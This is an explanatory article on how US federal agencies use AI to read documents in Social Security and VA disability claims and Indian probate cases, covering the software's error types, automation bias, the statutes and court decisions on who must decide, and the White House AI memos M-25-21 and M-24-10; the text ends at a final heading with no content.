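# Human review of AI-read documents in US federal benefit and Indian probate cases

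## Where does AI enter a federal benefit or probate case, and who decides it?

Several US federal agencies use artificial intelligence to read the documents they rely on to decide people's cases. The Social Security Administration (SSA) and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) use it for disability claims. The Department of the Interior uses it for the estates of American Indians and Alaska Natives who owned land or money that the government holds in trust. The software sorts documents, copies facts from them, checks for missing documents and, in some programs, summarises the file. The agencies say that a person still makes the final determination, which is the official, appealable decision to grant, deny or change a benefit, or to name heirs and their shares.

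The stages of such a case are easy to see in Indian probate, because one office builds the file and another decides the case. Suppose a widow dies without a will. She owned a quarter of a parcel of trust land on a reservation and had four children, one of them adopted.

### Why the federal government handles her estate

Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, the government broke up reservations that tribes had held in common and allotted parcels of 40 to 160 acres to individual members. Much of this land is still trust land, meaning the United States holds the title for the benefit of the Indian owner. Owners of "restricted" land hold the title themselves but cannot sell without the Interior Secretary's consent, and probate treats the two alike. When an owner died, the heirs inherited shares in the ownership, but nobody divided the land itself. *The Department of the Interior's Tribal Probate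 Process* (2024), a Congressional Research Service report, gives the example of an owner who leaves four children, each of whom leaves four more, so that after two generations sixteen people own one undivided parcel. Another generation at that rate would make sixty-four owners. Selling or improving the land can require every owner's approval.

Congress stopped making allotments in 1934, but the existing ones kept being divided among heirs. State inheritance law long governed who inherited them, and Congress came to blame it partly for this division. The American Indian Probate Reform Act of 2004 replaced it with a federal probate code, which applies unless the Interior Secretary has approved a tribe's own code. The federal process covers only trust and restricted land and trust funds, not other property such as a car or an ordinary bank account.

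If the law divides her quarter equally among her four children, each receives a sixteenth of the parcel. But if the file names only three, they each receive a twelfth and the fourth gets nothing. The mistake then passes into the next generation's probate files.

### The file from intake to appeal

Intake starts when someone reports the death, which anyone may do at any time. The Bureau of Indian Affairs (BIA), or a tribe that has taken over its probate work, verifies the death and finds out whether the widow owned trust property.

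Most of the AI enters at the next stage, case preparation, which involves gathering, sorting, extracting from and summarising documents before anyone decides the case. *Your Land, Your Decision*, a Bureau of Indian Affairs (BIA) guide for landowners, says the probate file needs, among other things, a death certificate or an affidavit in its place, any wills, tribal enrollment numbers, names and addresses of possible heirs, sworn statements about paternity, creditors' claims, and records of marriage, divorce, adoption and changes of name. Families can now upload these papers to an electronic system whose tools "extract, organize, and validate" the contents before BIA staff submit the file, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Launches Electronic Probate System to Modernize Trust Estate Services* (2026).

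Interior's Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) makes the determination. It assigns the case to a judge or an attorney decision maker, who serves as the adjudicator, the official with legal authority to decide. OHA sends an incomplete file back to the BIA. If the file is complete, the judge normally holds a hearing, takes testimony under oath and issues a written decision. But if the widow had left only trust funds of $300 or less, a judge or attorney decision maker could have decided from the file alone.

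At least 21 days before a formal hearing, OHA mails a notice to the possible heirs named in the file, the listed creditors and anyone else it has identified, and posts a public notice. After the hearing, the judge mails the decision to the interested parties. The mailing list for the hearing notice depends heavily on case preparation. A child left out of the file is the person most likely to spot the mistake, but gets no letter unless OHA learns of that child some other way.

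Anyone harmed by a judge's decision has 30 days to ask the same judge for a rehearing, and can then appeal to the Interior Board of Indian Appeals. Someone challenging an attorney decision maker's order can instead seek de novo review, a new decision on the whole case without deference to the first. If nobody objects, the agencies wait at least 15 more days before the BIA's land records office changes the title and the Bureau of Trust Funds Administration pays out the money. An overlooked heir can still petition to reopen the case within a year of discovering the error.

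Disability claims pass through the same stages, but different people handle them. The table follows the Social Security Administration's *Disability Evaluation Under Social Security* and, for the notice stage, the Louisiana Department of Health's *Disability Claims Process Flow Chart*. For veterans, it draws on the Department of Veterans Affairs' *The VA claim process after you file your claim* and on *VA Disability Benefits* (2024), testimony by Elizabeth Curda of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Curda separates the two jobs that VA claims processors do.

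| Stage | Social Security disability | VA disability compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | An SSA field office takes the application and checks non-medical rules such as age and work coverage. | VA receives the claim. |
| Case preparation | A state agency, the Disability Determination Services (DDS), collects medical records and may order an examination. | A Veterans Service Representative gathers the evidence; VA may ask for an examination. |
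| Determination | A DDS disability examiner decides, usually together with a medical or psychological consultant. | A Rating Veterans Service Representative, or rater, decides entitlement and sets the disability percentage. |
| Notice | The DDS reports the result to SSA, which notifies the claimant. | VA sends a decision letter; a Veterans Service Representative authorizes any payment. |
| Appeal | A different DDS team reconsiders. After that come an administrative law judge, SSA's Appeals Council and federal district court. | The veteran may appeal. |

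The three differ in how far preparing a case is separated from deciding it. A DDS both develops the medical evidence and rules on it. At VA, different employees of the same department do the two tasks. An OHA judge receives a file assembled by another office or a tribe, and may never have seen the papers in any other form.

### What the software does to a document

"AI" here covers several separate operations, each of which can go wrong in its own way. The Department of the Interior's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), a published account of the personal data in its probate system and the risks to that data, lists "AI misinterpretation of legal documents" among those risks. Reviewers can see some errors on their screens, but finding others requires opening the original document.

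Character recognition turns the picture of a page into searchable text. It typically fails by misreading a character. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a birth year of 1961 looks plausible even when the worn certificate has 1967, and a reviewer can correct it only by checking the certificate.

Classification labels each document by type, such as will, death certificate or marriage license. Suppose the software labels the adoption decree in the widow's file as general correspondence. A reviewer who opened the decree would see the error in seconds, but would have no reason to open it because nothing in the list of documents looks odd.

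Extraction copies specific facts, such as a name or a date of death, into data fields. An Interior official told the news site FedScoop that AI could read birth and death certificates to help with data entry. VA already has a system that pulls data from death certificates when it handles claims for death benefits, according to the department's inspector general (VA OIG). A typical error is to take the right kind of fact from the wrong place on the page, such as entering the date a registrar signed the certificate as the date of death. A reviewer who can't see the certificate can catch this only if the date conflicts with something else on the screen, such as an earlier burial date.

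A completeness check tests whether a file holds every document the case needs. Wrongly marking a file complete is harder to notice than wrongly marking a birth certificate missing, because staff will look for a missing certificate and find it, but nobody searches a file marked complete. The check also depends on knowing which documents to expect. A file needs an adoption decree only if there was an adoption, so if the decree has been misclassified as "correspondence", the widow's file may pass. VA claims processors see something similar. At an April 2026 hearing, a senior benefits official described screens that show the employee "this has been satisfied, this piece has been satisfied", according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026).

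The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, describes a VA tool that sorts through the key evidence and compiles a summary sheet for the claims processor. The usual danger is that the summary leaves something out, which a reader cannot tell from the summary alone. Checking it properly means going back to the file, and the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) notes that one disability claimant's medical records can run past 1,000 pages. Another VA official told the April hearing that if data appears to be missing, the decision-maker can go and find it. This works only if the decision-maker notices the gap.

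AI's role goes furthest when it drafts a decision, because a draft supplies reasons as well as facts. VA has reported that generative AI, the kind that writes text, will be able to handle "preliminary adjudication", according to GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas (Thomas (2026), in *VA Disability Benefits*). SSA told the National Academy of Social Insurance's task force that it might use such tools to help write determinations. The likely error is a reason that the evidence does not support. At the April hearing, Representative Maxine Dexter presented a VA document that, Dexter said, explained a veteran's employability by referring to Google and then used language that looked AI-generated. Dexter was judging by how the passage read, which does not prove that AI wrote it. A reviewer could notice a citation to Google just by reading the draft, but would need the medical record to catch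 a misreported medical finding in ordinary official prose.

These errors also build on one another. In the widow's file, the software never extracts the adopted child's name because the decree is mislabeled. The completeness check passes, and a summary lists three children. A reviewer who compares these outputs with each other will find that they agree.

### Deciding, approving and automation bias

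"Human in the loop" means that a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. The term does not specify which person, at which stage, or how much of the case that person reviews. For example, a BIA specialist who confirms a date extracted by AI is in the loop, but the judge, not the specialist, has the power to name an heir.

A person who decides a case works from the evidence, can reach a different result, and must be able to give reasons for it, while a person who only approves starts from an output and lets it stand unless something looks wrong. Job titles don't determine which of these a person does. A rater who has full authority over a claim (the next section covers the source of that authority) but reads only the summary sheet before signing is, in practice, approving the software's selection of evidence. The National Academy of Social Insurance's task force warned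 about handing important decisions to technology "with only a token human role". It added that human oversight can erode as tools improve, even where an agency has taken clear steps to keep a person making the final determination.

A VA technology official told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee", FedScoop reported. That assurance was limited to disability claims. For death benefits, VA's automation uses rules to generate both decisions and notification letters, according to the VA Office of Inspector General.

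Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight. The task force describes it as an adjudicator's "uncritical acceptance of an automated recommendation" and considers it largely unconscious. It may be barely noticeable while a tool is new and staff are still testing it, then grow as they get used to it. A heavy caseload adds to the temptation to accept the output without checking it.

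That description fits one of the two forms, the error of commission, in which the reviewer accepts a wrong output. The BIA specialist sees the registrar's date in the field for date of death and confirms it. In the other form, the error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the software did not flag it. The completeness check does not flag the widow's children, so the specialist doesn't ask about them, and the file goes to OHA with three names in it. The specialist could have compared the date on the screen with the certificate, but the screen shows nothing to compare for the fourth child, and the specialist would have to think of opening a document marked "correspondence".

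## Does the law require a human to decide?

None of the main provisions on who decides an Indian probate case, a Social Security disability claim or a veteran's claim mentions automation or AI. They give particular officials the power to decide, and those officials can delegate it to other officials and staff. The natural reading is that an agency may not delegate the decision itself to software. The law is much vaguer about how much of the file the official must read. This vagueness is the harder problem in the widow's case, where a judge with full legal authority could sign a decision naming only three heirs because the software had mislabeled the fourth child's adoption decree.

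### Who holds the power to decide

In Indian probate cases, the Interior Secretary "shall ascertain the legal heirs" of a landowner who dies without a will, after notice and a hearing (*Ascertainment of heirs of deceased allottees; settlement of estates; sale of lands*, 25 U.S.C. 372). A judge appointed by the Secretary may hold the hearing (*Indian probate judges*, 25 U.S.C. 372-2). Both sections still had this wording in the summer of 2026, according to updated copies of the U.S. Code. In 1916 the U.S. Supreme Court noted that a 1910 act had restored the power to determine heirs to the Secretary and made the resulting decisions final. Congress opened those decisions to judicial review in 1990.

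The American Indian Probate Reform Act's inheritance rules, in the U.S. Code's *Descent and distribution*, refer to the Secretary, to "the official authorized to adjudicate" and to a "decisionmaker". Under these rules, a single fact can determine who inherits. If the widow had owned 4 percent of the parcel instead of a quarter, her oldest eligible child would have inherited her entire interest under the default rule, and a misread birth year could have changed who that was. With some exceptions for older adoptions, the U.S. Code recognizes an adopted heir only through a state or tribal court decree, or through an adoption that BIA or the tribe has recorded. The mislabeled decree may be the only document in the file that qualifies the fourth child as an heir.

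Of the three programs, Indian probate has the clearest requirement of a human adjudicator. Once BIA has sent over the file, a judge or attorney decision maker must conduct the case and issue a written decision (25 CFR part 15). *Indian Probate Hearings Procedures* (43 CFR part 30) defines both an Indian probate judge and an attorney decision maker as OHA attorneys. In a formal case, the judge must decide the issues of fact and law, list each heir's name, birth date and relationship to the deceased, and sign the decision. But much of this requirement is in regulations, which Interior wrote and could amend.

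Social Security law is least strict about who decides at the initial stage. The U.S. Code's *Evidence, procedure, and certification for payments* (42 U.S.C. 405) directs the Commissioner of Social Security to make findings and decisions. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* lets the Commissioner delegate that work to "officers and employees of the Administration". But states make most initial disability determinations. The statute, published by the Social Security Administration as *Disability Determinations* (42 U.S.C. 421), gives them to "a State agency" without specifying who in the agency must decide. Regulations have filled that gap. The Federal Register's *new disability claims process* (2001) described a team of a medical or psychological consultant and a disability examiner who were jointly responsible for most determinations.

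One subsection comes close to requiring review by a qualified person. Before an initial determination, the Commissioner must make "every reasonable effort" to ensure that a physician (for physical impairments) or a psychiatrist or psychologist (for mental impairments) has completed the medical part of the review and any assessment of what the claimant can still do. According to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code, the subsection covered only denials involving mental impairments until Congress rewrote it in 2015. The duty does not guarantee this review, because a reasonable effort can fail. The subsection also does not define "completed", so a doctor who signs an assessment drafted by software has arguably completed it.

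Congress also requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of the states' findings that an applicant for disability insurance is disabled, and to do so before acting on them. No such quota applies to denials, where an overlooked medical record does the claimant most harm.

Under the U.S. Code's *Veterans' Benefits* (38 U.S.C. 511), the Secretary of Veterans Affairs "shall decide all questions of law and fact" that a benefits decision requires. The next section lets the Secretary delegate decisions to "officers and employees", whose decisions carry the same force as the Secretary's own. A VA regulation (38 CFR 3.100) extends this delegation to the staff who adjudicate claims, including raters. On appeal, the Board of Veterans' Appeals assigns a case to a member or a panel, who "shall make a determination" under the U.S. Code's *Assignment of members of Board*.

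An agency could reply that its head still decides when software only applies rules that the head has approved. VA already works this way for some death benefits, where its automation generates the decision and the letter. The best precedent for this argument is *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). SSA had published tables, known as the grid, that determine whether suitable jobs exist for someone of a given age, education, work history and physical ability. The Supreme Court upheld the tables, allowing the agency to settle a general question once, by regulation, while an adjudicator still found the facts about each claimant.

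A fixed rule that pays a death benefit when certain boxes are ticked looks much like the grid. Using a language model to weigh two doctors' conflicting reports looks different, because no official has decided in advance how it should weigh them and the public has had no chance to comment on the method.

### The constitutional minimum

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving people of property without due process of law, meaning fair procedure. The Fourteenth Amendment puts the same limit on states. Statutes and regulations can add to that minimum but cannot reduce it.

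In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that New York City had to hold a hearing before stopping a resident's welfare payments. Recipients were entitled to notice of the reasons, a chance to speak and to question adverse witnesses, and an impartial decision maker. The decision maker had to rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and state the reasons and evidence behind the result. The justices were writing about human officials and did not consider whether a machine could decide. Still, several of these duties are hard to meet with a system when no one can determine what its decision was based on.

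Six years later the Court took a more flexible line. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge had lost Social Security disability benefits on the strength of a paper file, with a hearing available only afterwards. The Court found that enough, and set out three factors for judging any procedure:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how far another safeguard would probably reduce the risk;
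- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

The Court's reasons for ruling against Eldridge bear directly on AI. It trusted the paper file partly because disability decisions usually rest on doctors' reports, which it considered more reliable than the contested personal testimony common in welfare cases. It also stressed that before payments stopped, the agency told the recipient its tentative conclusion, summarised the evidence it thought most relevant, and let the recipient see the file and respond.

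Suppose a woman on disability benefits is due for one of the periodic reviews the law requires. An AI summary of her records leaves out a specialist's report that she cannot sit for more than an hour. The examiner reads the summary, concludes that she could do desk work, and ends her benefits.

Her private interest is substantial, since months can pass before a hearing restores the money, but the *Mathews* Court ranked it below the welfare recipient's because disability insurance does not depend on financial need. The second factor depends on error rates. For example, if the summary omitted decisive evidence in 2 percent of 100,000 such reviews and examiners caught half of the omissions, 1,000 people would be wrongly cut off. Having examiners spend ten more minutes per review in the original records would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly 17 hours for each error avoided, even if the extra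 reading caught every remaining omission. A court might or might not think that worth the money.

Sending the woman the AI summary before the decision would cost far less. She knows which doctors she has seen and could point out the missing report. Some claimants would be too ill to respond or would not see why the omission mattered. The safeguard still fits the reasoning in *Mathews* well, because the Court had counted on the recipient seeing a summary and being able to correct it.

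Courts applying the test look at the risk of error across cases generally, which favors the agency. One bad summary does not make the procedure unconstitutional. The woman would need to know how often the summaries omit important evidence, and the agency is the party in a position to measure that.

First-time applicants have less certain protection. In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), the Supreme Court noted that it had never held that applicants, as distinct from current recipients, have a protected property interest in benefits. But in *Cushman v. Shinseki* (2009), the Federal Circuit, which hears veterans' appeals, held that veterans who meet the legal conditions for disability benefits have a protected interest in them. Philip Cushman's VA file contained an altered copy of a medical record, and the alteration made it look as though he might manage lighter work. The court held that the altered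 record had denied him a fair hearing. An AI summary that changes what a doctor wrote would give a veteran grounds for a similar complaint. Cushman could compare the altered page with the original, but a veteran can check a summary this way only after learning that it exists and getting a copy.

The strongest constitutional argument in the widow's case is about notice. *Tulsa Professional Collection Services v. Pope* (1988), a state probate case, required actual notice to creditors whose identities were known or reasonably ascertainable. The same reasoning should protect an heir whose adoption decree is in the government's own file. The child may not need a constitutional argument, because the Code of Federal Regulations requires OHA to send notice to potential heirs "named in the probate file", and a child named in the decree is named in the file however the software labeled the decree.

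### Considering the evidence through a subordinate

Officials were deciding cases without reading the full file long before computers. *Morgan v. United States* (1936) concerned an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that capped the fees livestock sellers could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute required a "full hearing", but the sellers alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on what employees told him.

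Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote for the Court that "the one who decides must hear". Hughes did not mean this literally. An examiner could take the testimony, and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyze it, but the officer who made the decision had to "consider and appraise the evidence" that justified it. The Court called this duty "not an impersonal obligation" and compared it to a judge's.

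One argument for letting software do the subordinate's sifting is that *Morgan* regulates the conduct of the person who decides, and Hughes put few limits on the help that person could use. Officials have always relied on indexes, digests and staff memos, which also omit things. A good tool could even bring the adjudicator closer to the evidence by linking each sentence of a summary to its source page. An agency can also measure the tool's errors by running it on thousands of old files, and it rarely tests a staff attorney that way.

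On the other side, the word "competent" matters. A judge can ask a staff attorney why a document is missing from the memo, and can learn from experience whose memos to distrust. The attorney can notice something odd and raise it without being asked, and can be held responsible for careless work. A chatbot will also give an explanation if asked, but it may not describe how the summary was actually produced. More fundamentally, leaving a document out of a summary is a judgment about relevance, which in a disability or probate case is partly a legal question. If software leaves out a document and the adjudicator never learns of it, no person has decided that question.

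The first argument is persuasive for searching and sorting, where the adjudicator then reads the documents, but much weaker for a summary that replaces them. *Morgan* requires the adjudicator to appraise the evidence, and nobody can appraise a report without knowing that it exists. It is also uncertain how far *Morgan* reaches, because it interpreted a statute that required a full hearing. Probate is fairly similar, since section 372 requires a hearing, but a state examiner or a VA rater usually makes the first decision without one.

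Interior's regulations contain a careful version of the arrangement that Hughes described. A judge may appoint a "master" to hold hearings and write a report recommending a decision. The master must mail the report to all interested parties, who have 30 days to object. The judge then reviews the record and the objections, and adopts the recommendation only if the evidence and the law support it. The regulations define a master as a person, so this rule gives families no right to see or contest a list of heirs that software has compiled. They can inspect the probate record if they know there is a case.

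The stockyard dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1938, and the sellers won again, on a different point. The Secretary had testified that he dipped into the record, which included some 10,000 pages of testimony, read the briefs and consulted his staff. The Court did not object to that. It objected that he had adopted findings prepared by the officials who had pursued the case against the sellers, without giving the sellers a chance to see or answer them. The parallel with AI is incomplete, because software is not the claimant's opponent in a benefits case. But a claimant who is not shown the software's summary is also unable to answer a document that may have decided the case.

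### Why it is hard to prove that nobody read the file

The 1936 duty is difficult to enforce because of a later ruling in the same litigation, *United States v. Morgan* (1941). When the dispute was back in the trial court, lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened. Courts do not examine judges on how they reached a verdict, and Frankfurter thought administrators deserved the same respect.

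Courts also presume that officials did their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise, a doctrine called the presumption of regularity. In *Gonzales v. West* (2000), the Federal Circuit held that courts must presume VA reviewed all the evidence in a veteran's record unless something specific indicates that it did not. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a rater who signed had read everything or only the AI summary.

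The Supreme Court allowed exceptions in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). Officials might have to testify if they left no findings to explain a decision. Where formal findings exist, a challenger must first make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior. Adjudicators in all three programs normally issue written decisions, so claimants will usually have to make that showing and will rarely succeed.

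Computer records might change this, because a case management system may log which documents a user opened and for how long. If the log showed that a judge signed a decision on a 1,000-page file without opening any of it, that could be the specific evidence courts ask for, and nobody would have to question the judge. An agency would probably object that such logs are another way of probing an official's thinking, or that they fall outside the official record. The objection has some force, since a judge may have read a printout. Even so, the 1941 decision protects an official's thinking rather than the conduct that a log records.

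### What a duty to give reasons adds

Claimants can seldom find out what an official read, so they depend on the official's written explanation. When SSA rules wholly or partly against a disability claimant, the U.S. Code requires a statement in understandable language that discusses the evidence and gives the reasons. VA's notice of a benefits decision must summarise the evidence considered (38 U.S.C. 5104). The Board of Veterans' Appeals has the most demanding duty. It must base its decision on "the entire record" and give its "reasons or bases" on every material issue of fact and law (38 U.S.C. 7104). In Indian probate, the judge must cite the applicable inheritance law and describe each heir's share.

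These duties matter in court because *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) confines judges to the grounds that the agency itself gave, so government lawyers cannot save a bad decision by finding a better argument later. The explanation "the system flagged it" would not satisfy a duty to discuss the evidence. If a veteran sent in a specialist's letter and VA's summary of the evidence leaves it out, the veteran can challenge that omission as a specific error.

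Giving reasons helps less when nobody notices an omission. A judge could explain flawlessly why the widow's three listed children each take a twelfth of the parcel, but the decision would not mention the fourth child, and a reviewer would have no reason to look for one.

Written reasons have served as indirect evidence that an official thought about the case, because they used to be hard to write without doing so. Drafting software can now produce plausible reasons for a result the official has barely considered. Once the official signs them, they count as the official's own, and courts will presume that the official meant them.

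### Advice and promises

The Constitution, statutes, regulations and court decisions described so far bind the agencies, though Congress can rewrite a statute and an agency can amend its own regulations. White House policy on AI, including memorandum M-25-21, gives agencies separate instructions, which the next section covers.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, can only advise. Its statement *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) warned that staff may rely too much on an AI system and miss its mistakes, and that if officials follow its output by reflex, practical authority can move from them to the system's designer. The Conference thought some over-reliance might be tolerable where a system has recently proved much better than the alternatives. It urged agencies to ensure that the responsible officials have enough knowledge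 and power to answer for decisions made with AI. A claimant cannot win a case by showing that an agency ignored this advice, but a lawyer might cite it to show what a reasonable safeguard looks like under the second *Mathews* factor.

A private insurance case suggests how a promise of human judgment can become enforceable. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and families alleged that the insurer had let an algorithm override doctors when it cut off nursing care under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead, because the insurer had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions. The judge had not yet decided whether the allegations were true. Veterans have no such contract with VA, so they could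 not sue for breach of contract over its assurance to Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim.

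## What does White House policy require of agencies that use AI in these cases?

White House policy requires human oversight, staff training and a way to appeal whenever an agency uses "high-impact" AI. But each agency decides which of its tools are high-impact, and nearly all of the policy's safeguards apply only to those tools.

The policy is a memo called *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21 for short, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and manage their programs. The memo covers Interior, SSA and VA, as well as AI that others use on an agency's behalf. That arguably includes AI used by the state offices that decide disability claims for SSA.

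Claimants cannot enforce the memo. OMB states in a footnote that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so a veteran could not overturn a denial just by showing that VA had skipped a test the memo requires. But like the Administrative Conference's advice, the memo might help a lawyer show what a reasonable safeguard looks like.

Software that only follows human-written rules does not count as AI under the memo. VA's automation of death benefits may therefore fall largely outside it, although the part that reads death certificates could still count as AI. Oddly, this exclusion means that a system that decides claims can face fewer requirements than one that only summarises them.

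### The "principal basis" test

AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, and access to government programs and critical services. Denying someone disability benefits plainly has such an effect, so most disputes will be about "principal basis", which OMB does not define.

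OMB's phrase is "a principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. An examiner who relies equally on an AI summary and a doctor's letter has two. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think tank's analysis of agencies' AI use, gives the phrase as "the principal basis", which is a harder test to meet.

OMB also states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency can't avoid the label just by pointing to the examiner who signs the decision. A footnote beside that statement seems to conflict with it. It allows AI to be part of a decision pipeline in a sensitive field without being high-impact if its output does not actually serve as a principal basis for the decision.

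The two statements are compatible because the test concerns the basis for a decision, not who approved it. Writing that "a human makes the final decision" is therefore not enough. The agency needs to show that the human had a basis for deciding other than the AI's output.

OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. The category for benefits includes adjudicating requests for "critical federal services, processes, and benefits" and determining whether someone is still eligible for ongoing benefits. Disability claims and periodic disability reviews fit easily. OMB does not mention probate, though settling an estate that the government holds in trust could be a critical "process". (The next section covers how Interior classifies its own tool.)

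The presumption is weaker than it sounds, because it applies only to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Read literally, the policy requires an agency to decide whether a tool meets that test, which is the hardest question, before the presumption can help. In practice, agencies have treated the categories as subject areas and then excluded particular tools on the ground that they are not a "principal basis" for decisions.

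To exclude a tool, an official must send written documentation of the determination to the agency's Chief AI Officer, the senior official responsible for the agency's use of AI. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the determination at any time and must give it to OMB on request. The determination does not need approval from anyone outside the agency, but the agency must publish a summary of it and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows.

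In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for federal agencies, interpreted how the test applies to hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM generally does not consider an AI output a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. OPM added that human oversight alone does not exempt a tool. The official's own review has to justify the decision.

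Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that under this reading a tool could assess, summarise and recommend job candidates without any of the safeguards applying. OPM's memo does not govern benefit claims, but agencies that decide them could easily make the same argument.

### Two tools put through the test

Suppose a disability examiner receives a 600-page file as a single scan. An AI tool labels each page as a medical record, work history or correspondence, and puts the pages in order. The examiner reads all 600 pages and denies the claim. The labels save time, but the denial rests on the medical evidence, so the tool is not high-impact. OMB's footnote about decision pipelines applies well to this case.

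Suppose the tool labels a surgeon's letter "correspondence", and the examiner reads only the pages labeled "medical". The label has determined what evidence the examiner saw. But it is awkward to call the label a "basis" for the denial, because the denial rests on the pages the examiner did read. The widow's adoption decree raises the same problem.

But the test covers actions as well as decisions. The label was the principal basis for leaving the letter out of the evidence, an action that had a significant effect on the claimant. Elsewhere in the memo, OMB warns about this kind of risk, describing AI that "performs a background task or silently declines to take an action". But that warning is not part of the definition of high-impact AI, and an agency could read the definition more narrowly.

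A second tool summarizes the same 600 pages in two, and the examiner reads nothing else before denying the claim. Because almost everything the examiner knows about the claimant comes from the AI, the summary is clearly a principal basis for the denial, even though the examiner signs it. The agency could not rely on OPM's reasoning either, because nobody reviewed the supporting data.

An agency will usually classify a tool before staff start using it, so it has to predict how they will use it. If the instructions tell examiners to open the records behind every finding, the agency can reasonably treat the summary as an aid. But if the backlog grows and examiners are opening very few of those records six months later, the tool has become high-impact even though the software hasn't changed.

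The agency may not find out, because OMB's requirements for monitoring and operator training apply only to tools that already have the label. An agency can still check voluntarily, for example by looking at how often examiners open the original records.

### The seven minimum practices

OMB requires seven practices for high-impact AI, the first of which is testing before deployment. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code can still submit documents and check the output. For example, it could run a summary tool on several hundred old disability files and compare the summaries with the originals.

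The second is an AI impact assessment, which covers the tool's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the tool must look for gaps, and an official must sign to accept the risk. GAO (2026) found that, as of January 2026, OMB's government-wide guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

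The third practice is to keep monitoring the tool after deployment, including for changes in how staff use it. Agencies must do the testing and periodic human review "where feasible".

Fourth, agencies must ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" so that operators can "interpret and act on" the AI's output and manage its risks. The training should cover the particular system and how staff use it, so a general online course about AI would not be enough for an examiner who relies on medical summaries. OMB doesn't specify what "assessment" involves. It could be a short quiz, or it could mean giving examiners summaries with deliberate errors and counting how many they catch.

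It is also unclear who counts as an operator. A BIA specialist who confirms extracted dates is surely one. An OHA judge who receives the finished file may never use the tool, though the judge has the greatest need to know what the tool tends to miss.

The fifth practice requires agencies to ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". Much depends on how "suitable" is interpreted, because OMB does not state which person must oversee the AI, how much of the file that person must read, or whether anyone must approve an output before it takes effect. An examiner who checks every summary would provide oversight, but arguably so would a manager who samples one case in a hundred.

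"Intervention" at least implies that someone can stop or change the output. The tool must also have a fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm, when this is practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices. In a benefits office, the fail-safe might send a file to a human processor whenever the software cannot read a page.

M-25-21 therefore doesn't strictly require a human in the loop. Agencies that promise a person will make every final determination go beyond what OMB requires.

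The sixth practice, on remedies and appeals, requires agencies to give people affected by AI-enabled decisions "timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate". Agencies may extend or adapt an existing appeal process. All three programs have one, so this practice may require little of them. OMB does not require whoever hears the appeal to work without the AI output. If a second disability examiner reads the same summary as the first, they may repeat the first examiner's mistake.

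Appeals are also harder if nobody kept the summary. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists several circumstances that help determine whether an AI output is a federal record, including whether the agency relied on it in making a decision. An agency that tells OMB its examiners don't rely on the summaries also gives itself a reason not to treat them as records. A summary could still be a record for other reasons, such as being put into an agency system.

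The seventh practice is to let staff and the public submit feedback on the AI, "where appropriate", and to use that feedback in decisions about it.

### What the 2024 memo required

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, the Biden administration memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (OMB, 2024). The older memo also used the "principal basis" test in its definitions, but its presumption was broader because it applied to AI that agencies used to "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. A summary that an examiner reads before turning to the original records could easily influence the outcome without being a principal basis for it.

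Excluding a tool was also harder. Only the Chief AI Officer could do it, based on a documented risk assessment, and the officer had to report the determination to OMB within 30 days.

Several protections against poor human review disappeared in 2025. The 2024 memo required training to combat problems "such as automation bias", a term that M-25-21 does not use. The 2024 memo also required agencies to identify which decisions AI could not act on without additional human oversight.

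Claimants lost two protections when M-25-21 replaced M-24-10. The earlier memo required agencies to notify people when the use of AI resulted in an adverse decision about them, and OMB gave the denial of benefits as an example. It also required agencies, where practicable, to let people opt out of the AI in favor of a human alternative. M-25-21 contains no general duty to do either. *Who Governs Government AI* (Langevin, 2026), an article for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the change as a move towards remedies after the fact.

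Under the 2024 memo, SSA should have told the woman whose AI summary left out her specialist's report that AI had contributed to the loss of her benefits. She would not necessarily have received the summary, but she would have known to ask for it. Under M-25-21 she can still appeal, but she may never learn that the summary existed.

Dropping the notices is defensible. If nearly every decision involves some AI, claimants would learn very little from a standard sentence disclosing it. OMB also wanted to remove requirements that slowed agencies down.

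### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

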